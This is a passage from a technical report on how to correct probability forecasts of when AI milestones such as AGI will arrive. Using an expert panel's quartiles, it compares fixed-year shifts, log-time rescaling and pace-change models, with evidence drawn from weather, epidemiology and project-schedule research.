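# Correcting forecast distributions of AI milestone arrival dates

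## Forecasts of arrival dates as probability distributions

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often give the year in which a machine will first pass some test, do some job, or match people at nearly all their work. AI researchers give such dates in surveys, forecasting platforms collect them, and the heads of AI companies offer them in essays and interviews. Some of these groups have repeatedly put their dates too late, and others have put them too early. Correcting the next forecast for such a pattern is harder than it looks, because a careful forecast spreads probability unevenly over a range of dates, and there are several ways to move a range.

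The arrival date of an AI milestone is the date on which something first meets the milestone's stated definition, and small changes in the wording of that definition can move it by decades. As Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The remaining time is the number of years from the day of the forecast to the arrival date. Most of the arithmetic below uses remaining time, because a forecast of 2050 implies 24 more years if it is made in 2026 but only 4 if it is made in 2046.

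Forecasters state their uncertainty in one of two formats. In the first, the survey fixes a probability and asks for a year. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), an early survey of expert opinion, asked by what year respondents would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence, with a "never" box as another option. The survey is older than its posting date, as its menu of years began at 2012. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Each such year is a quantile, the date by which the forecast gives a stated probability of arrival. The 50% quantile is the median, and the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles together are the quartiles.

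In the second format, forecasters give the probability that the milestone will arrive by a specified year. Plotting these probabilities against time gives the cumulative distribution F(t), the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. If F(20) is 0.3, the forecaster gives a 30% chance of arrival within twenty years. A quantile is the value of t at which F(t) reaches a given probability, so in principle the two formats should agree.

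In practice, the two question formats produce different forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 researcher survey, which asked half of its respondents for the number of years until a given probability and the other half for the probability at fixed years. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the first group's median answer for a 50% probability was 20 years. In the second group, the median probability was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. This 20-year gap due to question format is much larger than a proposed correction of a few years.

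### The expert panel's forecast of AGI

To compare corrections, this report applies them all to the same forecast. That forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of roughly monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, alongside a group of forecasters with strong records and a sample of the public. Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

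The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two forecasts about AGI from the LEAP panel. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. Panelists then forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065.

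AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In each one, it must beat a 90th-percentile professional, by the standard of human performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post defines AGI more loosely, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Strictly, the milestone is reached when a majority of the panel judges that a qualifying system exists, which could happen before or after one first appears.

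The quartiles describe only the cases in which AGI arrives this century, which have a probability of 80%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and an overall median somewhere in the mid-2050s. The corrections apply to the conditional forecast, so the comparison excludes the 20% chance of no arrival before 2100.

Counted from May 2026, the quartiles are remaining times of about 13, 24 and 39 years. Three points are not yet a curve, though, and the corrections need one. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the time until a part fails, does the job here:

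F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/31)^1.43)

In this Weibull curve, 31 is the scale in years and 1.43 is the shape parameter, k. The outer quartiles, 13 and 39 years, determine both. Their ratio, 39/13 = 3, must equal (ln 4 / ln(4/3))^(1/k), so k is about 1.43. Either quartile then gives a scale of about 31 years. The median was not used in the fit, so it can serve as a check.

| Quantile | Date | Remaining time | Fitted F(t) |
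|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | 13 years | 25.1% |
| 50% | 2050 | 24 years | 50.0% |
| 75% | 2065 | 39 years | 75.1% |

The match is partly luck, because a curve with two parameters can always pass through two points but will usually miss the third. For instance, a lognormal curve through the same outer quartiles would have its median at 22.5 years.

About 3% of the fitted curve falls after 2100, although the forecast assumes arrival before then. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) gives the standard way to condition a distribution on an interval, which is to subtract the probability before the interval from the cumulative probability and divide by the probability inside it. Here that means dividing F(t) by about 0.97 and stopping the curve at 2100. This would make the median less than a year earlier and the upper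 quartile about two years earlier. The 3% stays in because these shifts are small relative to the corrections being compared and the simpler formula is easier to follow.

The tails deserve more caution. The experts gave no dates below the 25% quantile or above the 75% quantile, so the formula alone determines how half of the probability is spread. Murphy and colleagues, who fit curves to LEAP answers on other questions, warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails for this reason. Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 researcher survey and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They fitted a gamma curve, another two-number family, to each respondent's answers before averaging. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, which cut the chance of a later arrival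 from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski also found that replacing these curves with ones that pass through every answer barely changed the average across respondents, so the distortion mainly affects individual forecasts.

Probably nobody on the panel holds the distribution formed by 2039, 2050 and 2065, which is also a problem with treating them as one forecast. LEAP takes the median of everyone's 25% answers, then separately the median of everyone's 50% answers, and so on, so the three medians may come from three different people. Murphy and colleagues say that a range built this way is not a typical confidence interval, and one of their questions shows that it can understate the spread of the experts' forecasts. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median quartiles were 9% and 28%. When they pooled the experts' individual distributions into one mixture, the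 quartiles were 7.3% and 34.6%.

The pooled range is wider because it includes the disagreement between experts, which accounts for about half of the total variation across LEAP's questions. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, likewise explains that averaging forecasters' probabilities tends to give a wider curve than averaging their quantiles, because it adds their disagreement about the centre to the spread. A pooled version of the AGI forecast would very likely run wider than 13 to 39 years. The fitted curve is best read as a convenient summary of the panel's central answers. It is good enough for seeing what a correction does to a forecast, but it is weak evidence for the true chance of AGI in any particular year.

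### Reading the curve

The early tail is the probability of arrival before a stated near date, and the late tail is the probability of arrival after a stated distant date. The fitted curve gives about a 7% chance of arrival within five years, by May 2031, and about a 14% chance that arrival takes more than fifty years.

Hazard is the chance of arrival in the next short interval, given no arrival yet. The fitted curve's hazard rises with time because its shape number is above 1. With a shape number of 1, the hazard would stay constant, as it does for radioactive decay. The chance of arrival is about 0.7% in the first year. If ten years pass without AGI, the chance in the eleventh is 2.9%, and after 24 years without AGI, the chance in the 25th is 4.1%. A correction that looks harmless on the cumulative curve can distort the hazard, for example by assigning a large chance of arrival to the first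 few months.

Log time is the logarithm of the remaining time. Equal distances in log time are equal ratios of years, so the step from 6 to 12 years is as long as the step from 12 to 24. The choice of scale changes which way the forecast is skewed. In plain years, the panel's lower quartile is 11 years below the median and its upper quartile is 15 years above, so the forecast stretches further towards late dates. In log time it stretches further towards early dates, because the median is 1.85 times the lower quartile and the upper quartile is only 1.63 times the median. Spread means how far apart the quantiles lie, measured in log time unless stated otherwise. In the panel's forecast, the upper quartile is 3 times the lower quartile.

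The remaining terms are for comparing a forecast with what happened. The error ratio is the actual remaining time divided by the forecast median. If the panel agreed in May 2031 that AGI exists, the error ratio would be 5/24, or about 0.21. The ratio is easy to compute but does not account for the forecaster's uncertainty. A miss of that size would count heavily against a forecast with quartiles of 22 and 26 years, but much less against the panel's.

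The PIT (probability integral transform) value does take account of it. It is the probability the forecast gave to the milestone arriving by the date it actually arrived. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) writes it as u = F(y), where y is the observed outcome. For arrival in May 2031, the panel's PIT value would be 0.07. One low value proves little, since a correct forecast will produce a value of 0.07 or less 7% of the time. Over many forecasts, though, a correct forecaster's PIT values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field's theory and practice, describes the usual patterns in a histogram of PIT values. A hump in the middle means that the forecast distributions were too wide, a U shape means that they were too narrow, and a systematic bias tilts the histogram to one side. For arrival dates, a cluster of values near 0 means that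 milestones kept arriving earlier than the forecasters expected.

Errors in AI forecasts can be correlated, a problem that *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* raises for tests of whether PIT values are evenly distributed. If AI progress in general runs faster than a panel expected, thirty of the milestones it forecast may all arrive early, and the thirty low PIT values then carry far less information than thirty independent ones would.

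The other is censoring, which occurs when a milestone has not yet arrived, so we know only that its remaining time exceeds the time elapsed. If AGI has not arrived by May 2036, we will know only that the remaining time was more than ten years and that the PIT value will be above 0.18. Scoring only the milestones that have arrived would be badly misleading. If a hundred unrelated milestones each had exactly the panel's curve, and every curve were correct, about 18 would have arrived after ten years, all with PIT values below 0.18. Anyone who scored those 18 alone would wrongly conclude that the forecasters had been much too pessimistic about the pace of AI.

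### Corrections with the same median

Suppose someone believes the panel's dates are too late and corrects the median from 2050 to 2042. With that median, the lower quartile could stay at 2039 or move earlier, to 2035 or 2031, and the upper quartile could vary even more. For a government deciding what to prepare in the next five years, the lower quartile may matter more than the median. The chance of AGI within five years rises from 7% to 25% if the lower quartile moves to May 2031, but need not change if it stays at 2039.

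Each correction rule fills in the rest of the curve differently. To make the rules comparable, we set each one to shorten the median remaining time from 24 years to 16, which moves the median arrival date from 2050 to 2042. Otherwise, differences in the tails would partly reflect how strongly each rule was applied, not just the shape it produces. We could hold the mean equal instead, but the mean depends on how far the late tail stretches, which the experts never supplied.

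The 8-year change is illustrative, chosen to be large enough to make the differences visible, and is not an estimate of the panel's bias. Estimating that bias would require forecasts whose outcomes are already known, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

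## Moving every date earlier by a fixed number of years

The simplest way to correct a forecast that looks too late is to subtract the same number of years from every date in it. If T is the remaining time in the original forecast and d is the size of the correction, the corrected remaining time is

T′ = T − d

The corrected date falls within t years whenever the original date falls within t + d years, so the corrected cumulative distribution is

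F′(t) = F(t + d)

On a graph, the curve slides d years to the left and keeps its shape. With d = 8, the panel's quartiles of 13, 24 and 39 years become 5, 16 and 31 years, or 2031, 2042 and 2057. The outer quartiles are still 26 years apart, but the shift has also had the unintended effect of raising the ratio of the upper to the lower from 3 to 6.2.

Subtraction is ordinary textbook advice. *Residual diagnostics*, a chapter on checking forecasting methods, tells readers whose errors average m to "simply add m to all forecasts". Here m would be minus 8. The advice works if the error is the same size for every forecast, which Davydenko and Goodwin (2021), in *Assessing point forecast bias across multiple time series*, call mean bias. They contrast it with regression bias, where the error depends on how large the forecast was. A correction that the economist Henri Theil proposed in 1966 handles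 both, by fitting a line through past forecasts and outcomes:

corrected forecast = a + b × original forecast

The fixed shift is the special case where b is 1 and a is −d. Applying it means assuming that if a panel's forecast is eight years too late for a milestone it expects in 40 years, its forecast is also eight years too late for a milestone it expects in two years. The corrected forecasts would put the first milestone 32 years from now and the second six years ago.

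Averaging forecast errors can give a misleading estimate of d because remaining times are skewed, with a few very long waits pulling up the average. If the panel's fitted curve were exactly right and many unrelated milestones followed it, they would take 28 years on average, but the median would be 24. Someone who averaged the errors measured from the median would conclude that the panel's dates were four years too early and would shift a forecast that was already correct. Davydenko and Goodwin therefore treat the median error as the more relevant measure when outcomes are skewed.

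### Probability before the present

The probability that the shifted forecast gives to arrival before the day of the forecast is

F′(0) = F(8) = 1 − exp(−(8/31)^1.43) ≈ 0.134

After the eight-year shift, about 13% of the probability lies between May 2018 and May 2026, although AGI had not arrived when the panel answered. The figure depends on the choice of curve, and the lognormal through the same outer quartiles puts 10% there. But any forecast that gives some chance of arrival in the next eight years will, after an eight-year shift, put probability on dates that have already passed.

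Weather forecasters also have to correct distributions that include impossible values. Wind speed and rainfall cannot be negative, but a bell curve centred on a low value puts some probability below zero. Forecasters can either move that probability to zero or delete it and rescale the rest. *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid* (Scheuerer and Möller, 2015) deletes and rescales for wind speeds at 286 German stations, on the grounds that the wind can be very light but is never exactly zero. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) does the same for wind, but for rainfall it moves the probability to zero, since days without rain are common.

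For the AGI forecast, the rainfall repair gives a 13% chance that AGI arrives on the day of the forecast. The quartiles stay at 5, 16 and 31 years, because all the probability that moved was already below the lower quartile. The next twelve months add only 2.3%, and it takes almost six years from the forecast date to add another 13%. The jump on the first day is a problem because nothing in the panel's answers suggests that AGI was about to appear on a particular day in May. And if the day passes without AGI, the forecaster has to delete the 13% the next morning and rescale what remains, which is the other repair.

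Deleting and rescaling gives the curve

G(t) = (F(t + 8) − F(8)) / (1 − F(8))

This has no jump, but it undoes much of the correction. G reaches one half when F(t + 8) reaches 0.567, which happens when t + 8 is 27.4 years. The new median is therefore 19.4 years, which is 4.6 years earlier than the original median instead of the intended eight.

G is the panel's original forecast conditioned on AGI not having arrived by May 2034, with every date then moved eight years earlier. Eight years without an arrival shorten the expected remaining wait only because the fitted hazard rises with time. If the hazard were constant, the remaining wait would stay the same, and shifting and rescaling would leave the forecast unchanged, however large the shift. If the hazard fell over time, the "correction" would make the median later.

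The deletion is also odd because the 13% consists of the fastest scenarios the panel considered, those in which AGI comes within eight years. Someone who thinks the panel underestimates the pace of AI should want to keep these scenarios most of all.

It is still possible to choose a larger shift so that the median comes out at 16 years after rescaling. The shift has to satisfy

((d + 16)/31)^1.43 − (d/31)^1.43 = ln 2

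and the solution is d ≈ 19 years. F(19) is 0.39, so this version discards 39% of the panel's original probability. In effect it takes the panel's view from May 2045, on the assumption that AGI has still not arrived by then, and presents it as a view from 2026. The shift has to be so large because each extra year does less than the one before: the first year of shift brings the rescaled median forward by about ten months, and the nineteenth by less than three.

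| Version of the forecast | Probability before the present | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's forecast | none | 13 years | 24 years | 39 years |
| Shift of 8 years, no repair | 13%, left in the past | 5 | 16 | 31 |
| Shift of 8 years, immediate arrival | 13%, moved to the first day | 5 | 16 | 31 |
| Shift of 8 years, rescaled | 13%, deleted | 9.2 | 19.4 | 33.7 |
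| Shift of 19 years, rescaled | 39%, deleted | 7.2 | 16.0 | 29.3 |

I would not put much weight on the 19 years, though.

The figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. The lognormal alternative has a hazard that eventually falls, and no shift brings its rescaled median below about 16.1 years. The median reaches that minimum with a shift of between 15 and 16 years, and larger shifts make it later again. The target is therefore reachable under only one of the two curves, although both match the panel's outer quartiles.

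Scheuerer and Möller fit their parameters with the deletion already applied, so the actual correction matches the intended one. Likewise, a shift estimated from past AI forecasts should be the d that fits best after rescaling, not the average error in years.

The two repairs are also the ends of a range. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024) uses a formula for rainfall with a free probability L at zero. The equivalent for arrival dates is

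L + (1 − L) × G(t)

Setting L to 0 gives the rescaled forecast, and setting it to F(8) gives the one with the 13% jump. Values in between make sense only if there is a real chance that the milestone has already happened without anyone confirming it.

### Where a fixed shift fits

Moving every date earlier by a fixed number of years can make sense when recognition comes long after the event. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, which govern million-dollar prizes for famous unsolved problems in mathematics, require at least two years to pass after publication before the institute considers a solution. The solution must also have won general acceptance among mathematicians. To convert a forecast of when a prize will be awarded into a forecast of when the proof will be published, a forecaster should subtract at least two years, whether the proof is imminent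 or forty years off.

This kind of shift need not wrongly move probability into the past. A forecast consistent with the award rules gives no chance of an award in the next two years unless somebody has already published a solution. If somebody has, the probability moved into the past is the chance that this solution is correct. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a current example in which an AI system seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, but formal validation could take several years.

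Epidemiologists use the same shift to estimate infection dates from reported cases. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* calls the method mathematically incorrect but tolerable if the delay is short, accurately known and not very variable. The method works reasonably well on simulated cases with short delays but fails on deaths, where the delay is longer and varies more between patients. Subtracting the average delay also doesn't remove the extra spread caused by variation in the delay. An AI forecast corrected this way for slow recognition would likewise have the right centre but remain somewhat too wide.

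The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question may also have a recognition lag, since it is about when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. But an eight-year lag is hard to believe for a panel surveyed so often, and it would imply a 13% chance that AGI already existed in May 2026.

A fixed shift can also correct forecasts that underestimated how capable AI already is. Suppose some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, and the best current system is three times as capable as forecasters thought. Tripling takes about 1.6 doublings, so every milestone on that trend will arrive 1.6 doubling times earlier than forecast. If forecasters have the rate wrong instead, the error grows with the distance to the milestone, so the correction should be multiplicative.

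*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) combines a fixed shift with one that depends on how far away the milestone is. It forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Over three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The forecasts rely on the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo's median moved partly because he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. On a simple trend that doubles every four months, that brings the milestone forward by a little over six months, however far away it is. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months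 to 4, and the effect of this change depends on the milestone's distance.

The choice between subtracting a fixed number of years and scaling the forecasts proportionally matters little when all the milestones are about equally far away. If a panel's median forecasts are all three years ahead and the milestones typically arrive six months early, subtracting six months and multiplying by five-sixths give the same medians. This record supports a six-month shift for other three-year forecasts, but it can't show whether the same shift would hold for a 24-year forecast, because estimating how the error changes with distance requires forecasts at different distances.

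### From short-range errors to long-range dates

Most AI forecasts that anyone can score today looked only a few years ahead, so their average error may be a poor guide to how many years to subtract from a forecast of 2050. One problem is that short-range forecasts have little room to be too late. A milestone forecast for two years from now can arrive at most two years early, whereas one forecast for forty years from now can arrive decades early. The average error in years may therefore be small simply because the forecasts were short-range.

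The errors in Todd's examples differ widely. Most forecasters expected AI to reach a three-hour METR time horizon, at 80% success, by the end of 2026, and it did so about eight months early, in April. Todd expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in 2030. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, which he counts as more than three years early. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the Millennium kind. If the September 2026 result holds up, that forecast was about 28 years too late, and no single shift would correct both it and the three-hour forecast. An eight-month shift would move the 2054 forecast only to 2053, and a 28-year shift would move the end-of-2026 forecast to 1998.

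These cases probably exaggerate how fast errors grow. A thirty-year forecast made in 2024 can be scored in 2026 only if the milestone came extremely early, so the list omits the thirty-year forecasts that are still on course. An average would still be useless here, because the mean of the three errors is more than ten years, comes almost entirely from the mathematics survey, and fits none of the three forecasts. Davydenko and Goodwin warn of the same problem with sales data, where a product sold in millions dominates the average over one sold in single units.

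There is a more general reason to expect larger errors at longer range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts of the cost of 53 technologies. They model the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random shocks that never fade. If μ is the true trend and m the forecaster's estimate of it, the error after τ years is

(μ − m) × τ + the sum of the shocks

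The error from a wrong trend grows in proportion to the forecast horizon. Shocks also accumulate, even when the forecaster has the trend right, but only the trend error produces a consistent bias in one direction. The data concern costs, not arrival dates, but many AI milestones are points on a trend, and a wrong trend moves distant points more than near ones.

Under Kokotajlo's two doubling times, a milestone four doublings away takes 22 months at the slower rate and 16 at the faster one. If the faster rate is correct, a forecaster who assumed the slower one would be six months too late. For a milestone forty doublings away, the same mistake would make the forecast five years too late. Someone who had scored only the near milestone and subtracted six months from both dates would correct only a tenth of the error in the distant one.

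Fitting Theil's line instead of a single shift would help in principle, but it requires more data. Scheuerer and Möller needed 30 to 80 past forecasts at each weather station to estimate three parameters reliably, and those forecasts were made less than a day ahead. Records of AI forecasts contain far fewer independent outcomes, and almost none come from forecasts made as far ahead as the panel's.

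## Rescaling the remaining time, and changing the spread

If errors grow with distance, multiplying the remaining time makes more sense than subtracting from it. Multiplying by 2/3 brings the panel's median from 24 years to 16, just as the eight-year shift does. But it takes only four months off a date one year away, and 13 years off a date 39 years away.

Multiplication is a special case of a rule that draws a straight line in log time:

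ln T′ = a + b × ln T

Without logarithms, the rule is T′ = e^a × T^b, where T is the original remaining time and T′ is the corrected one. The number a moves the distribution, and b changes its spread. When b is 1, the rule multiplies every remaining time by e^a. In log time, the quantiles move closer together if b is below 1 and farther apart if it is above 1. The panel's upper quartile is 3 times its lower quartile, so the corrected upper quartile is 3^b times the corrected lower one.

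Unless b is 1, the value of a depends on whether T is in years or months. It is easier to write the rule in terms of the two medians:

T′ = 16 × (T / 24)^b

| Version of the forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's forecast | 13 years | 24 years | 39 years | 3.0 |
| b = 1 (constant factor of 2/3) | 8.7 | 16 | 26 | 3.0 |
| b = 0.5 (narrower) | 11.8 | 16 | 20.4 | 1.7 |
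| b = 1.5 (wider) | 6.4 | 16 | 33 | 5.2 |

None of these corrections puts any probability before the present. T is always positive, so T′ is too, however small T gets. The corrected curve is

F′(t) = F(24 × (t/16)^(1/b))

and at t = 0 this equals F(0), which is zero. The rule therefore needs neither of the repairs that the fixed shift needed, and the median stays at exactly 16 years.

Only the constant factor brings every date forward, because changing b moves some dates later. With b at 0.5, any date less than 10.7 years away in the original forecast moves later, so five years becomes 7.3. About a fifth of the panel's fitted curve lies in that range. With b at 1.5, dates more than 54 years away move later, so 70 years becomes 80.

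The choice of b also affects whether the hazard rises or falls over time. A Weibull curve stays a Weibull curve under this rule, but its shape parameter becomes 1.43/b. For b = 1.5 that is 0.95, which is just below 1, so the hazard falls over time and the probability density for AGI's arrival is highest at the very start. That would be hard to derive from the panel's answers.

### Two meanings of "compress"

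"Compressing" a forecast can mean two things. One is pulling all the dates towards the present, which a constant factor below 1 does. The other is narrowing the forecast around its median because it seems too uncertain. Applying b = 0.5 to the panel's forecast while keeping the median at 24 years gives quartiles of 17.7, 24 and 30.6 years. This moves the lower quartile almost five years later, whereas the constant factor of 2/3 moves it more than four years earlier, so a government worried about early arrival would draw opposite conclusions from the two corrections.

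Part of the confusion comes from the choice of scale. In calendar years, the constant factor also narrows the forecast, shrinking the gap between the outer quartiles from 26 years to about 17. In relative terms the spread is unchanged, because the upper quartile is still three times the lower.

Narrowing can also take place directly in calendar years, by multiplying each date's distance from the median by some number s:

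T′ = 16 + s × (T − 24)

This is Theil's line from the previous section, with s as its slope. Setting s to 1 gives the eight-year shift, and setting it to 2/3 gives the constant factor. The curve starts at the present only when s is 2/3. With s at 0.5, the quartiles are 10.5, 16 and 23.5 years, but the corrected distribution puts no probability on AGI arriving in the first four years. With s at 1.5, the lower quartile falls six months before the forecast date, and 26% of the probability lies in the past.

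Narrowing in log time with b = 0.5 also comes close to ruling out early arrival, since it leaves only about a 1.3% chance of arrival in those first four years. The gap is therefore a less serious defect than the probability the calendar version puts on past dates, which makes that version useless for widening a forecast whose early dates are close to the present.

### A constant factor as a steady change of pace

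Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. One of its standard models, the accelerated failure time model, assumes that a treatment or other influence multiplies the time to the event by a constant factor. Suppose a tenth of untreated patients die within one year and half within three. If a treatment doubles survival times, a tenth of treated patients die within two years and half within six. Crowther, Royston and Clements (2020), in *A flexible parametric accelerated failure time model*, note that medical researchers use such models widely, though much less than proportional hazards models, in which the influence multiplies the hazard instead.

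For the panel's forecast, a factor of 2/3 means that

F′(t) = F(1.5 × t)

The corrected probability that AGI has arrived after any number of years equals the original probability after 1.5 times as many years. The natural causal reading is that, in every scenario the panel considered, AI progresses at 1.5 times the pace the panel expected, from the first day until AGI arrives. A scenario in which AGI would take 24 years at the expected pace then takes 16, and one in which it would take 39 takes 26.

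A constant factor can be applied even if the expected progress isn't steady. Forecasters may already expect AI to speed up, and the factor shortens each stage of that progress by the same proportion. This works especially well for exponential trends. For instance, Kokotajlo's change of doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 cuts the wait for any milestone on the trend to 8/11 of its former length.

However, rescaling all the remaining time assumes that everything AGI depends on speeds up. Suppose five of the panel's 24 years were for building power plants, getting products approved and persuading the panel that AGI exists, and that none of this speeds up. The median would then be 5 + 19 × 2/3, or 17.7 years. These fixed delays take up a larger share of the wait if AGI was already going to arrive sooner, so a faster pace shortens the wait less.

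### When the pace itself changes

A constant factor stops working if the pace varies. Let v(u) be the actual pace after u years, as a multiple of the expected pace. The corrected remaining time is then the point at which accumulated progress reaches the amount that the original forecast required:

∫₀^T′ v(u) du = T

Three versions of v all give a median of 16 years:

| Pace relative to the panel's expectation | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
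|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times throughout | 8.7 years | 16 years | 26 years |
| 1.8 times for ten years, then as expected | 7.2 | 16 | 31 |
| As expected at first, then growing by 4.8% a year | 10.1 | 16 | 22 |

The ten-year burst gives the same median and upper quartile as the eight-year shift. Ten years at 1.8 times the expected pace produce 18 years' worth of progress, so any milestone not reached by then arrives eight years early. A temporary burst differs from a fixed shift only for milestones reached before the burst ends, and it never moves any probability into the past.

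A growing pace narrows the forecast instead, because more of the acceleration happens before distant milestones are reached. This gives b some causal meaning. A value below 1 suits progress that keeps gaining on expectations, and a value above 1 suits an early lead that fades. But the log-time rule implies strange histories if taken literally. With b at 0.5, progress would start from a standstill, take more than five years to reach the expected pace, and be three times as fast as expected by 2042.

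The pace of AI progress could change because AI systems may take over the research that improves them. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate in several hypothetical situations. METR describes a disagreement between those who expect automated AI research to transform the economy and those who doubt that the effect would be so dramatic. Any such acceleration would probably start some years into the forecast, so rescaling all the remaining time by a constant factor would misplace it.

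It would also be hard to predict from past errors. In the growing-pace example, milestones that arrive in the third year take about 93% of the forecast time. Applying that factor to AGI would move the median from 24 years to 22.3, when the correct answer is 16. After a temporary burst, the correction would instead be too large. Measuring the factor from milestones reached during the burst would give 0.56, which would put the upper quartile at about 22 years instead of 31.

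### Evidence from project schedules

Construction and software firms have long records of how late their projects finished, and they usually correct for lateness by multiplying the planned length. The best-known method is reference class forecasting, which the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed from work on optimism by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A planner collects similar past projects, works out how far each one overran as a percentage of its planned length, and extends the new plan by a percentage based on those overruns.

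*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) applied the method to 25 completed road projects. At the earliest planning stage, a planner who wanted a 50% chance of finishing on time had to add 26% to the schedule, and one who wanted an 80% chance had to add 75%. An eight-year plan would become about ten years at the median and 14 at the 80% quantile. The average overrun was 58%, more than twice the median, because a few projects ran extremely late. Among 863 road projects in 34 countries, the average was 38%.

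The method assumes that delays are proportional to duration, so these figures aren't evidence for it. Testing that assumption would require comparing long schedules with short ones. The closest comparison in the Hong Kong data is between planning stages, where the 50% addition falls from 26% to 22% and then to 8% just before construction. Long waits thus appear to overrun by a larger percentage than short ones, which would correspond to b above 1.

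However, the paper is inconsistent about when the clock starts. In a footnote it starts at the date of each estimate, but in the main text it always starts at the earliest stage. If the main text is right, the percentage overrun would shrink at later stages even if the factor on the remaining time never changed. Halfway through an eight-year plan, a 26% overrun on the four years left is a 13% overrun on the whole. Planners also know more by the later stages, so they may make smaller errors for reasons unrelated to how much time is left.

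Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, criticises the assumption that delays scale with planned duration and says he knows of no argument for it. He tested an alternative on 118 construction schedules, each with at least 1,000 activities. If delays scale with some feature of a project, dividing the delays by that feature should give similar values for every project. Dividing by planned duration reduced the share of projects above the most common value from 45% to 30%, while dividing by a measure based on the number of activities and the length of the longest one reduced it to 16%.

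I would treat this only as a reason for doubt about proportional delays. The delays came from a model, not from records of when the projects finished, and the model gives most of the projects a 95% chance of finishing at least about ten years late. By comparison, the Hong Kong roads took 8.9 years on average from start to finish. Vazquez also works for the company that supplied the schedules, and he says his measure still needs testing on historical delays.

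Software tasks provide a much better test because there are thousands of them, of very different lengths. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, analysed about 10,100 estimates that 22 developers at one company made between 2004 and 2014. Jones and Nichols (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, did the same for 61,817 tasks from 45 projects. Both pairs fitted the log-time rule, though not under that name:

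| Data | Fitted rule | Time unit | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Cullum | actual = 1.1 × estimate^0.87 | hours | just over 70% |
| Jones and Nichols | actual = 1.5 × estimate^0.85 | minutes | 52% |

So the errors were not quite proportional. In Jones and Cullum's data, estimates of about two hours were right on average, while shorter ones were too low and longer ones too high. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, and those estimated at 100 hours took 63. When Jones and Nichols combined tasks into larger pieces of work, the exponent rose to 0.94, close to a constant factor. With that exponent, work estimated to take ten times as long actually takes 8.7 times as long.

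Experiments by Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen, described in The Psychologist, seem to show the opposite pattern. People judged small amounts of work or time as disproportionately large. That should lead them to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, whereas the developers' longest estimates were the ones that were too high.

The two findings can both be true. The experiments measure how the estimate varies with the real size of a task, while the software regressions measure how the actual time varies with the estimate. A very long estimate is often long partly by mistake, so the actual time tends to be less extreme. Jones and Cullum's figures imply that a regression in the other direction, from actual time to estimate, would have an exponent of about 0.8, meaning that developers underestimated the tasks with the longest actual times most.

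The useful regression for correcting a forecast predicts the outcome from the estimate, since only the estimate is available in advance. In that regression, an exponent below 1 is weak evidence about the cause of the errors, because random noise in the estimates would produce it even if the developers had no tendency to misjudge long tasks. Noise in forecasts of AI milestones would have the same effect.

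### Two different values of b

It would be tempting to take 0.87 from the software data and use it to narrow the panel's forecast. That would be a mistake, because the developers gave single numbers, and the exponent describes how errors differed between short and long tasks. It does not tell us whether any one distribution was too wide. The log-time rule uses the same b for both, but a correction can separate them:

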